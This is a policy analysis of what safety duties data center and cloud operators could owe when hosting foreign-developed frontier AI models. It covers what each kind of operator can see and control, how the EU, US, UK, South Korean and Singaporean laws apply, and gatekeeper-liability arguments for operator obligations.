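# Safety Duties of Data Center Operators That Host Foreign-Developed Frontier AI Models

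## Who runs a foreign model's data center, and what they can see and control

A data center operator is a company that runs a building full of computers or rents out the computing inside it. Advanced AI models run in these buildings, often in a different country from the company that developed them. Safety duties for operators are obligations, some already law and many only proposed, meant to limit the harm a hosted model could do. They include checking who the customers are, keeping and reporting records, guarding the model against theft, and being able to switch it off. These duties are more pressing for foreign models because most laws on advanced AI bind the developer (the company that trained the model) or whoever supplies it, and the host state (the country where the data center stands) may have no practical way to reach a developer abroad. The operator has a building, staff and a power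 connection there.

The duties an operator can reasonably owe depend on what it can see and do, which varies widely among operators. A firm that rents out floor space may know little about its tenant's computers beyond their electricity use, while a firm that sells access to a model holds the model itself, and users' questions pass through its systems.

### Training, serving, weights and chips

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The developer trains the model with software that adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts an enormous body of text and other data well. Further training on smaller, chosen datasets then shapes how the model behaves. The finished weights are stored as a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer. Developers of open-weight models publish these files, while developers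 of closed models keep them secret and sell only the use of the model.

Serving a model, also called inference, means running its trained weights on machines that compute responses to users' prompts. One answer takes little computing, but a service with millions of users needs many copies of the model running at once.

Both jobs run on AI accelerators, specialized chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel; Nvidia's graphics processors are the best known. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined what firms that rent out computing could do for AI regulators, and some of their terms are useful here. A node is a single computer, which may hold several accelerators. A cluster is a group of linked nodes that work together, and a workload is a computing job, such as training a model. In 2024 they expected that training a frontier model, one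 at or near the most capable level of its time, would occupy tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast shared network. Few developers want to pay for that much hardware up front, so many rent it.

### Five kinds of operator

Of the operators, the colocation provider has the least access to the model. It supplies space, power, cooling and physical security, while the tenant brings its own machines. It meters the tenant's electricity for billing, but it can't log in to the machines or see what they compute. Its work still affects safety. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *How should data centre operators manage artificial intelligence compliance risk* (2025), lists a site's physical security and the availability of its computing among the factors that determine how well an AI system withstands attack.

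A cloud provider owns the machines and rents them out. Some customers rent bare machines, which are whole physical computers, and install all the software themselves. The provider can still restart, wipe or disconnect each machine, but it usually runs no software of its own alongside the customer's. Other customers rent virtual machines, which are created by the provider's software, the hypervisor. It sits between the hardware and the customers and gives each customer what looks like a separate computer. The hypervisor can pause or delete a virtual machine, and in principle it can read the virtual machine's ordinary memory unless the hardware encrypts it.

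In practice, cloud providers do not look at customers' code and data, which are off limits by design. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024, and also read providers' privacy policies. Providers already collected customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, the type of hardware and the hours billed, and power use and network traffic within the cluster. Some also recorded how busy each chip was. A regulator could trust some of these records more than others. A customer can fake much of its identity information, but can hardly alter the record of which machines it rented and for how long. It could also disguise its pattern of power and network use, though this would probably reduce performance.

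The same study found that cloud providers can easily close a customer's account and routinely do so. But it found that they could not act against one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, because they do not know which of their machines are running that model.

That finding does not carry over to a managed model service, which Heim and colleagues left outside their scope. Here the operator loads the model itself and sells access to it, so it knows which model is running. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs such a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* says that the developer delivers its model and Amazon copies the software into an account that Amazon's team owns and operates. Each developer has a separate account of this kind in each region where Bedrock runs, but cannot access it and so cannot see the logs or what users write. Poolside,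 a developer that offers its models this way, describes the arrangement to customers in the same terms. AWS also sells configurable content filters that run outside the model, which give the operator some influence over what the model will do for a user even though the operator did not train it.

Lastly, a developer may run its own site. It then sees and controls everything, with no independent firm between it and the model. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Chinese internet companies have spent the past two years building data centers in Southeast Asia. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer that runs its own site should not escape an operator's duties by classifying its computing as internal use.

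In the table, "yes" means the operator has the information or power in the ordinary course of business, without breaking a contract or building new tools. Heim and colleagues' evidence covers rented machines as a group, but the table separates bare from virtual machines based on who administers each layer of software.

| | Colocation provider | Cloud provider, bare machines | Cloud provider, virtual machines | Managed model service | Developer at its own site |
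|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees: customer's name | Tenant only | Account holder | Account holder | Account holder | Its own users |
| Sees: bills | Space and electricity | Machines and hours | Machines and hours | Use of each model | Internal accounts |
| Sees: power draw | By rack or room | By machine | By physical machine | Yes | Yes |
| Sees: network traffic (volume, not content) | Only on lines it supplies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
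| Sees: chip use | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Sees: prompts and outputs | No | No | No, though technically possible without encryption | They pass through its systems; storage depends on the model and the customer's settings | Yes |
| Sees: weights | No | No, though they sit on its hardware | No, though they sit on its hardware | Holds a copy | Yes |
| Can: cut power | Yes, by rack or room | Yes, by machine | Yes, by physical machine | Yes | Yes |
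| Can: end one job | No | Only by stopping the machine | Only by stopping the virtual machine | Yes | Yes |
| Can: close an account | Can end the lease | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can: change a model's settings | No | No | No | Partly: filters, usage limits, whether to offer the model | Yes |

A managed service or a developer that rents its building or machines shares the power switch with whoever owns them.

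### Three recurring cases

Three situations bring a foreign model into a local data center, and they put the operator in different columns of the table.

In the closed-model case, a data center runs a foreign developer's unreleased weights locally to serve users. Amazon does this when it serves Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, models from the American company Anthropic, through Bedrock from a region outside the United States. For most models on Bedrock, Amazon does not store prompts or answers. For these two, according to AWS's *Data retention*, requests fail unless the customer has agreed to let Amazon keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let its staff review them. Anthropic made human review a condition of access, but Amazon does the reviewing and Anthropic does not receive the content. Customers who want an exemption for a Claude model must ask Anthropic.

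What this operator sees therefore depends partly on contract terms. The same machines and staff produce a month of reviewable records for Fable 5 but none for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model that does not require retention. If a customer lets Bedrock route requests between regions, the retained text stays in the region that processed the request, which may be in another country.

A local operator, or one of its customers, can download and run a foreign open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public. Amazon did this in March 2025, when it added R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to its Bedrock service. DeepSeek had released the weights under a license that lets anyone use them, so it had no part in running Amazon's copy and could not switch it off. If a customer had instead run the same files on a rented virtual machine, Amazon would have seen a paying account and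 chip usage, but might never have learned which model was running. In EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026), the finance chief of SAP, a German business-software company that offers more than 70 models through one of its products, says clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere it should not go.

In the rented-compute case, a foreign developer rents chips in another country to train or run its own model, and keeps the weights to itself. Dina's *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent is to rent 100,000 advanced chips in data centers outside China through the American cloud provider Oracle, for about $7 billion. That is enough hardware for frontier training on the scale Heim and colleagues described. AsiaOne's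 *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), relying on three people familiar with the matter, reports that in November 2026 Chinese companies were hurrying to rent chips abroad before the US government could restrict their remote use of advanced chips.

### Several operators at one address

Each case so far has had a single operator, but real sites often have several layers of operators. One example is a data center at Glomfjord, inside the Arctic Circle in Norway, run by the British cloud company Nscale. The site uses prefabricated units and has 30 megawatts of capacity, supplied by hydroelectric power, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*.

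The next layer up is the chips and their financing. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a $105 million loan agreement, with Macquarie Bank acting as agent, that finances 2,304 Nvidia B200 accelerators at Glomfjord. The agreement refers to a cloud services contract between an Nscale company and Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., a company in Singapore. The Financial Times identified Spring as a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and reported that it brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's sales in 2025. Above ByteDance are the users of any models the chips trained or served, who would deal with ByteDance and have no contract with anyone in Norway.

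The Financial Times described the rental as legal. The link between Spring and ByteDance comes from the newspaper's reporting, since neither the loan agreement nor Nscale's share prospectus mentions ByteDance. A Norwegian official with only those two documents would have found a British landlord and a Singaporean tenant, but no Chinese developer.

It is harder to say how much Nscale could see, because it sells several kinds of service. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists bare clusters without preinstalled software, clusters with management software, and a ready-made inference service. "Cloud services" could mean any of these. If Spring rented bare machines, Nscale would have known little beyond the hours, power and traffic they used. A law that classified Nscale by its main business would therefore suit only some of its customer relationships. It makes more sense to base an operator's duties on the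 service it sells in each contract.

Cutting power to the whole building is also an imprecise way to stop one tenant, because it could stop everyone else in it. A B200 draws about a kilowatt and the equipment around it draws nearly as much, so Spring's chips would use less than a fifth of the site's capacity.

Other sites involve more layers of companies. In announcing a $1.4 billion loan backed by its chips, Nscale (2026) said its services run in data centers it owns and in colocated ones, where another company is the landlord. At Barstow in Texas, Nscale is to install 104,000 accelerators in a leased facility to provide services for Microsoft, which has cloud customers of its own, Computer Weekly reports. For a planned site at Narvik in Norway, the energy group Aker was to provide cash and land, and OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was to be the main customer, according to Bloomberg's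 *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Even a developer with a whole campus to itself may have a landlord. OpenAI is leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). A software company such as SAP can add another layer by reselling models to clients who never deal with the firm that owns the machines.

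In a stack like this, each operator sees only part of the operation. The landlord knows the power draw, the cloud company knows who signed the contract, and the developer or reseller knows the model and its users. A duty addressed simply to "the operator" could fall on all of them, or each could assume that another was handling it. More such arrangements are coming. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that Nscale has deals at various stages with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies, including a plan for Tencent to lease about 6,000 newer Nvidia chips at its facility in Indonesia.

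## What AI laws and data center laws each leave out

Two bodies of law apply when a data center hosts a foreign model. AI laws place duties on the company that develops a model or brings it to market. Data center laws cover buildings and cloud companies, and are meant to keep services running and networks secure. A firm that hosts a frontier model could comply fully with both without ever learning what the model can do.

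### Laws about models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, has the widest reach of the AI laws. It defines an "operator" as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorized representative, importer or distributor (European Commission, *Article 3*), so a company that only runs a data center does not count as one.

A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as a bank does when it installs a chatbot. An authorized representative is a person or company in the EU that a provider has appointed in writing to carry out its obligations. An importer is a person or company established in the EU that puts a system on the market there under a foreign company's name. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available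 in the EU.

A managed model service that sells a foreign model from an EU region is probably neither an importer nor a distributor as the EU AI Act defines those terms. Both definitions refer to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes part of a system once someone builds a product around it. Little would change if the service did qualify, because the Act's duties for importers and distributors cover only high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants.

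A host can still become a provider, though rarely. The European Commission explained its view in guidelines of July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, supplying a model through a cloud service counts as placing it on the market, and the law firm Freshfields notes that copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure counts too. But the developer normally remains the provider. In an example from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, and the company hosting the repository does not become the provider. A managed service like Bedrock does more than a repository, since it runs the model and charges for it, so the example does not fully settle who the provider is in that case.

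A host becomes a provider if it retrains a model using more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model that took 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, that means more than about 3.3 × 10^24, which is a major training run in itself. Adding filters or adapting a model to a customer's documents takes far less computing.

If a developer has explicitly excluded the EU from the places where others may use its model, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market also becomes a provider. A host could take on this role unknowingly by downloading a foreign open-weight model without reading the license. It would then have to produce a provider's documentation without the developer's training records. It is less clear whether a host counts as a provider if it offers only the bare model, with no system built around it. The guidelines do not bind courts, and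 only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

The Act requires foreign developers of closed models to appoint an authorized representative in the EU before they put a model on the market. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, a foreign developer of an open-weight model must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but it doesn't need a representative in the EU. The Act also places no duties on the company hosting the model in Frankfurt or Dublin as a host, even though that company is easy to find.

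Providers' obligations took effect on August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that violate them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can also request information, require a provider to reduce a model's risks, or order a recall. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These include DeepSeek's R1, which Amazon was selling by March 2025. A recall order sent to a developer abroad would not in itself delete the copies that hosts had already downloaded.

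Some of the Act's requirements affect hosts indirectly. A provider of a model with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider that rents its machines cannot guard the building itself, so it must require the data center operator to do so by contract. Osborne Clarke advises data center operators to review their customer contracts for this reason, including operators outside the EU whose customers serve people inside it.

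The Act's introductory text does mention data centers, but in connection with AI systems that monitor their fire alarms or water pressure. Such systems can count as high-risk, and Osborne Clarke expects operators to owe risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026) has since amended the Act to narrow the category to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or to property. A data center in the EU may therefore need a risk management system for the AI that monitors its fire alarms, but not for a frontier model it hosts.

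The same amendments ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Their introductory text suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could track and report misuse. The developer of a downloaded model no longer has that control, but the host may. However, the ban applies to providers and the people who use the system, and hosting a model does not by itself make a company either one.

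American state laws exclude hosts more clearly. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A cloud provider that has trained no such model has no duties under this law, regardless of which models it hosts. Companies the law covers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. These larger companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

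An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. The legislature left both duties out of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow SB 53 closely, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

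South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, comes closer to covering hosts. It applies to companies that develop AI and to companies that offer products or services using AI that someone else developed. A company offering a managed model service plausibly belongs in the second group, while one that only rents out bare machines does not. The Act's risk management duties, for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, apply to AI businesses in general. As written, they could cover a Korean cloud company serving a foreign model, though developers are the obvious target. Large foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

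### Laws about facilities

In October 2023, a cooling failure at a data center in Singapore disrupted several banks' online services for more than 12 hours, and 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists the outage among the reasons for new legislation. Data center laws address outages like this one, along with cyberattacks, and classify operators by how many people an outage would affect.

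The EU regulates data centers under NIS2, a network security directive that each member state writes into its own law. It covers companies that sell data center or cloud services and have either at least 50 staff or turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. It doesn't cover data centers that a company runs only for itself. *Data centres* (Dalton, Tirmizi and Wah, 2026) summarizes the main duties as risk assessment, incident reporting and accountability for senior executives. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

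If hackers broke into a data center and copied the weights of a developer's frontier model, the theft would compromise the confidentiality of data, and the operator might have to report it under NIS2. But if a customer follows its contract and uses rented machines to run a model that helps people attack hospitals, the operator has no incident to report, because nobody has breached the data center and nothing has gone offline.

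The UK is updating its equivalent rules through the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. According to its long title, the bill concerns the security and resilience of systems "used or relied on in connection with the carrying on of essential activities". The government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026). The bill would cover sites of at least 1 megawatt that serve other companies, and sites of at least 10 megawatts that a company runs for its own use. The British rules would therefore apply to a developer that runs a large site for its own use, although NIS2 does not.

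The bill, as Dalton and colleagues described it in January 2026, would require operators to manage risks to their systems, limit the effects of cyber incidents and report significant ones to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of global turnover, whichever is greater. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) adds that data center operators would have to identify customers likely to have been harmed by an incident and tell them about it.

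None of this is law yet. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, 2026, and the bill returns to the House of Lords on December 7. According to compliancehub.wiki (2026), the bill will likely have little practical effect until around 2028, even after it passes, because ministers must first consult on detailed regulations.

Ministers and peers have tried to bring AI into the bill. The government tabled an amendment on October 19 to help it learn how AI-related cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Peers have called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026).

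Another government amendment would let ministers stop operators of essential services from buying from high-risk suppliers, a term the bill does not define. Ministers might use this power to stop a British data center from buying a particular foreign model. But the power as described would not obviously cover a foreign developer that rents machines from the data center, because that developer is a customer rather than a supplier. In SC Media UK's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, Grace Carter of the software company Elastic says that the bill does not directly regulate frontier developers, so organizations that use AI in critical services may have to manage risks in models they do not fully control.

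Singapore's law is the newest of the three and the most specific about data centers. Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on October 7, 2026, as Lee reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026). The law creates two licenses. The security and resilience license covers colocation and cloud data centers of at least 10 megawatts, as well as cloud companies that earn an average of at least S$100 million a year over three years from users in Singapore. The other license, mainly about energy use, covers data centers of at least 3 megawatts. About two thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need the security license. A company that breaks the main duties under either license can face a penalty of S$1 million or 10% of its Singapore turnover, whichever is higher. The minister will choose when the law takes effect, and officials are still working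 out the detailed rules.

Under Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced in Parliament in September, when several companies share a site, the licensed operator is the one with the greatest authority over the site's operating, maintenance and environmental policies. This solves one problem that hosting foreign models raises, since a regulator dealing with a landlord, a cloud company and a tenant would at least know which of them is responsible for the building.

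Another provision would be useful for AI safety if it also covered an operator's tenants. An operator must tell the regulator within seven days of learning that someone has acquired 5% of its shares or votes, but it has no duty to find out who owns its tenants. An operator like Nscale in Singapore would have to report its own new shareholders at that threshold, but could rent thousands of chips to a company like Spring without asking who owned it.

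The operator must also make sure that its customers' machines meet energy-efficiency standards. Few of the laws considered here make an operator responsible for machines it doesn't own. If the operator breaks its license conditions, the regulator can reduce how much power the site may use for computing.

The law's emergency power is similarly limited to threats that arise from a danger to the continuous provision of a major digital service. If such a threat to national security, the economy or public health is serious and imminent, the minister can order any person or organization to act against it, and anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse faces up to ten years in prison. The minister could plainly use this power to keep a data center running during a cyberattack, but it would be poorly suited to stopping a model that was running normally and helping users do harm.

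Like NIS2, Singapore's security license excludes data centers that a company uses only for its own purposes. This exclusion makes sense if the concern is an outage that spreads to thousands of other businesses. It is hard to justify for model safety, because a developer that trains a frontier model at its own site may affect far more people than a medium-sized company that rents out data center space does.

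A data center's power capacity is a poor measure of the risk from the models it runs. A few machines drawing a small fraction of a megawatt can run a powerful open-weight model, yet a data center that small falls below both the British and the Singaporean thresholds. A site as large as Glomfjord, at 30 megawatts, would exceed both thresholds even if it only stored photographs. A power threshold might still help regulators find the few sites able to train a frontier model, but they would also need to know what each site used its power for.

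### Proposals in the US Congress

Federal proposals in the United States also address frontier models and data centers separately. On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published a package with one bill on each. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains both bills.

The Secure AI Act (S.5061) would require providers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before introducing the model into commerce. The agency could offer advice but could not forbid the release. Failing to give access would cost a provider at least $100,000 a day. The bill defines a frontier model by its performance on dangerous tasks, including tasks it could perform after modification, and sets no computing threshold.

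The data center bill (S.5054) would require sites with power demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose their electricity and water use, backup generators and certain land-use information. Operators that knowingly fail to do so could face penalties of up to $100,000 a day. The bill defines an "AI data center" as one with at least one graphics processor and at least 20% of the facility devoted to developing or operating AI, but it uses this definition only to decide which buildings lose a tax break unless they meet a green-building standard. Operators would not have to disclose whose AI is developed or run at their sites.

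The data center bill in Congress would void confidentiality clauses that block its required disclosures about water and electricity. Cloud companies often have good reasons for keeping customers' business private, but a similar provision could be useful in a safety law, because any requirement to report on tenants would conflict with the same clauses.

Under S.5061, if a foreign developer publishes an open-weight model on the internet and an American cloud company sells access to it, either company might be the one that introduces the model into American commerce. The host could comply fairly easily, since it holds a copy, and it is the company an American court can fine. If Congress wants the host to bear the duty, the bill should define the host as a provider in that situation. King & Spalding considers either bill unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

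Other federal efforts also focus on developers. In early June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to submit frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have advanced bipartisan proposals on AI transparency and safety standards. Leading AI companies have suggested a self-regulatory body for frontier development, modeled on the one that oversees American brokerage firms.

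King & Spalding's account of these efforts mentions no safety duty for data center operators. A future law that let the government block a dangerous model could still involve operators. If the developer were American, the government would send its order to the company that controls the model. If the developer were in Hangzhou and the weights were already public, the government would have to find each company running a copy and send it an order.

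### The three cases under these laws

When a model is closed, the foreign developer has substantial duties, but the host may have the evidence. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and report serious incidents. Amazon, which reviews Bedrock customers' exchanges with Claude Fable 5, might see signs of an incident before Anthropic does, but the Act does not require it, as host, to tell Anthropic or the authorities. A contract could fill this gap, and the developer has good reason to ask for one.

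There is no such contract with open-weight models, because a customer can run the files without dealing with the developer. A customer that builds a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, may have duties as a deployer, but someone who uses the model privately has none.

In the EU, the gap is widest when a developer rents compute, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the model reaching the European market. If a Chinese developer trained a frontier model in a German data center and released it only in China, those duties would not apply to the developer or the data center operator. They would apply if the developer later sold the model in Europe. They could also apply if the developer used the model internally for processes essential to a service it sells, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU.

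The table covers only these laws, not American export controls on chips. "Host" means a data center or cloud operator that only provides hosting.

| | Closed-model case | Open-weight case | Rented-compute case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer: full provider duties and an EU representative. Host: none | Developer: copyright policy and training summary, and full duties if the model has systemic risk. Host: none, unless it becomes the provider | Developer: none until the model reaches the EU market. Host: none |
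| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Large developers above 10^26 operations. Host: none | Same, if the state can reach the developer. Host: none |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developer, and possibly a managed model service | Possibly a managed model service; the developer may be hard to reach | Developer, if the model affects Korean users or markets. Host: none |
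| NIS2, Singapore's law, and the UK bill once in force | Host, if large enough: security and incident reports | Identical | Identical |
| Warner's S.5061, if passed | Developer: 21 days' access for the NSA | Unclear whether the developer or the American host must give access | Developer, once the model enters US commerce |
| Warner's S.5054, if passed | Host at 25 megawatts or more: energy and water disclosures | Identical | Identical |
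| What no one has to do | Pass warning signs from the host to the developer | Watch for misuse of a copy the developer does not control | Find out who stands behind the tenant, or what it is training |

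## Should an operator answer for what it hosts?

Under the laws described so far, an operator has almost no legal duties for the models it hosts. Whether it should have more is a version of the old question of when to hold someone responsible for harm by others that they could have stopped. Courts have sometimes held accountants liable for their clients' frauds, for example. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined one form of this responsibility, which he called gatekeeper liability and which applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Operators seem to qualify, because many developers depend on rented hardware.

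Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, lists the conditions Kraakman set for making someone a gatekeeper. Applied to operators, they give an argument with four premises:

1. Penalties on the wrongdoer, whether a developer or a user, do not deter enough harm.
2. Operators would not do enough about it of their own accord.
3. An operator can reliably prevent the harm.
4. An operator can detect the harm at a reasonable cost.

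When all four are true, a duty on the operator is likely to prevent harm more cheaply than pursuing the wrongdoer further. How many are true depends on the case and on the service the operator sells.

### Testing the premises

Penalties deter poorly when the wrongdoer is hard to find or has too little money to pay. Hu adds that the wrongdoer may be abroad, a problem Kraakman did not discuss. Prosecutors then depend on another government's help, and a victim who wins a lawsuit may find no assets to collect. Hu argues that established companies are easier to deter because they have money, reputations to lose, and employees who may report them.

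The developer of a closed model is usually an established company. Anthropic, for example, sells openly in the EU, where the Commission can fine it, so there is little need to punish Amazon for Anthropic's mistakes. The operator is needed more as a gatekeeper when a customer opens an account under a false name and uses the model for fraud. It is needed most when the model is open-weight, because the developer may have no office or assets in the host state and may not know who is running its model.

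Renting out compute raises a different difficulty. A gatekeeper blocks misconduct, but a foreign developer that only trains a model on rented chips may not be breaking any rule. The host state would first have to decide what foreign developers may not do on its territory. Without such a rule, an operator that turned the developer away would be acting on its own opinion.

Operators would do some safety tasks without being required to, but not others. Customers want secure machines, so large cloud providers already spend heavily on guards, locks and network defenses. Heim and colleagues judged that these measures would probably stop opportunistic attackers if customers also invest in security, but not skilled and persistent ones. A security law would therefore matter mainly for defending against attackers such as foreign intelligence services.

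Turning away customers costs an operator money. When one tenant brings in most of the sales, as Spring reportedly did at Nscale, the operator has little reason to ask who is behind that tenant. A contract with the model's developer can sometimes give the operator a reason, as Anthropic's review condition for Claude Fable 5 does for Amazon. The developer of an open-weight model has much less leverage, because hosts do not need its permission to run the model.

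An operator can prevent harm only if the wrongdoer cannot easily go elsewhere. Hu notes that wrongdoers can turn to gatekeepers who are less careful or easier to corrupt. Few companies can supply tens of thousands of advanced chips on one network, so an operator's refusal could seriously delay a developer in the rented-compute case. That may change, because newer training methods could let developers spread a frontier training run over scattered hardware, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains. The paper also points out that a single frontier-scale data center uses too much power and land to hide.

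An operator's refusal has much less effect when a model's weights are open. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes an argument by Alexander that highly capable open-weight models make controls on cloud companies partly obsolete, because people can run the models in many other places. Someone who needs one copy can buy a few machines, but someone running a fraud against millions of people needs many copies at once and probably has to rent, so operators keep some power over large-scale misuse.

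Detection takes much less work for training than for serving. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden of regulating frontier training is low because only a few companies can train such models, and only once or twice a year. An operator could examine each of those customers. But a popular model may have millions of users, who write far more prompts than any staff could read. *Beyond Training* notes that the companies that rent out training clusters also serve models. The same identity checks and record-keeping could therefore in principle apply to both, though the burden would not stay low for serving.

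Prevention and cost also depend on what the operator sells.

| | Can it reliably prevent harm? | Can it do so at reasonable cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Colocation provider | Rarely: it can cut power, but does not know what the tenant is running | No: learning more would mean getting into the tenant's own machines |
| Cloud provider, bare machines | It can refuse to supply a very large training run, but cannot single out a harmful model | Yes for its few largest customers, no for the rest |
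| Cloud provider, virtual machines | Much the same, though it can pause one virtual machine once someone has identified it | Much the same |
| Managed model service | Yes for its own copy, which it can filter, limit or withdraw; customers may find another host | Mostly: software can screen every prompt, while staff can review only a few |
| Developer at its own site | Yes | Yes, but it would be policing itself |

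A colocation provider meets neither condition. It can still identify its tenants, guard the building and cut the power when a court or regulator orders it to. But in that last case, the court or regulator has detected the harm and decided what to do about it, and the provider only carries out the decision.

### Four roles for companies that rent out computing

In the most detailed proposal for operator duties, Heim and colleagues want companies that rent out computing power to take on four roles. A securer protects a developer's weights, algorithms and training data from theft. A record keeper stores basic information about who used which machines, so that investigators can trace an incident. A verifier checks what customers say about themselves and their work, for instance that a customer who reported training several small models has not trained one large one. An enforcer limits or cuts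 off computing power for customers who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues rated record-keeping highly feasible because most of the relevant records already exist. They thought operators could probably verify customers' identities and distinguish a large training run from large-scale serving. Operators could not check what data a customer had trained on, or which safety tests it had run, without seeing the customer's code or data. An operator could therefore confirm that a customer had trained a very large model but could say little about its safety.

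Only the verifier and the enforcer are gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense. Guarding a building and keeping records don't require an operator to turn anyone away, so they can be worthwhile even where a determined customer could go elsewhere. Good records also make ordinary penalties more effective because they help investigators find the person who did the harm.

Heim and colleagues describe their proposal as a conceptual model, not a policy blueprint. They acknowledge that a customer could split a training run among several operators to stay below a reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. They respond that each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large operators to hide the next one. This works against developers at the frontier, but a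 developer content with a model of last year's size could stay under the threshold with a single operator.

The United States began to build a system of this kind. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for cloud companies to report large clusters and any foreign customers who used their services to train frontier models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the order assumed, without verification, that cloud companies could identify the relevant training and report it reliably. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the rules on foreign customers were still in draft, so it produced little evidence of whether cloud companies could do this.

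### Banks, websites, airlines and ports

Supporters of operator duties often draw an analogy with banking. *Beyond Training* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to make cloud companies check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks must do for their customers under anti-money-laundering laws. Regulators punish banks that do this badly. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeepers cites HSBC, which received an $85 million fine in 2021 for inadequate monitoring.

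The banking rules have a discouraging record. Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals, though Pol cautions that the data are too poor for these findings to be definitive. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that criticizes the rules, counts more than 28.7 million reports filed in the United States in fiscal year 2025, most about large cash transactions. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* quotes a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, that law enforcement agencies accessed less than 3% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023.

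It is hard to tell whether the rules deter crime. GAO (2024) found that the US government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies. According to Ferwerda (2018), the number of reports is little help. A rise could mean that money laundering is increasing, that it is falling because launderers avoid a country that catches them, or that banks have become better at spotting it. A regulator that judged data center operators by how many reports they sent would have the same problem.

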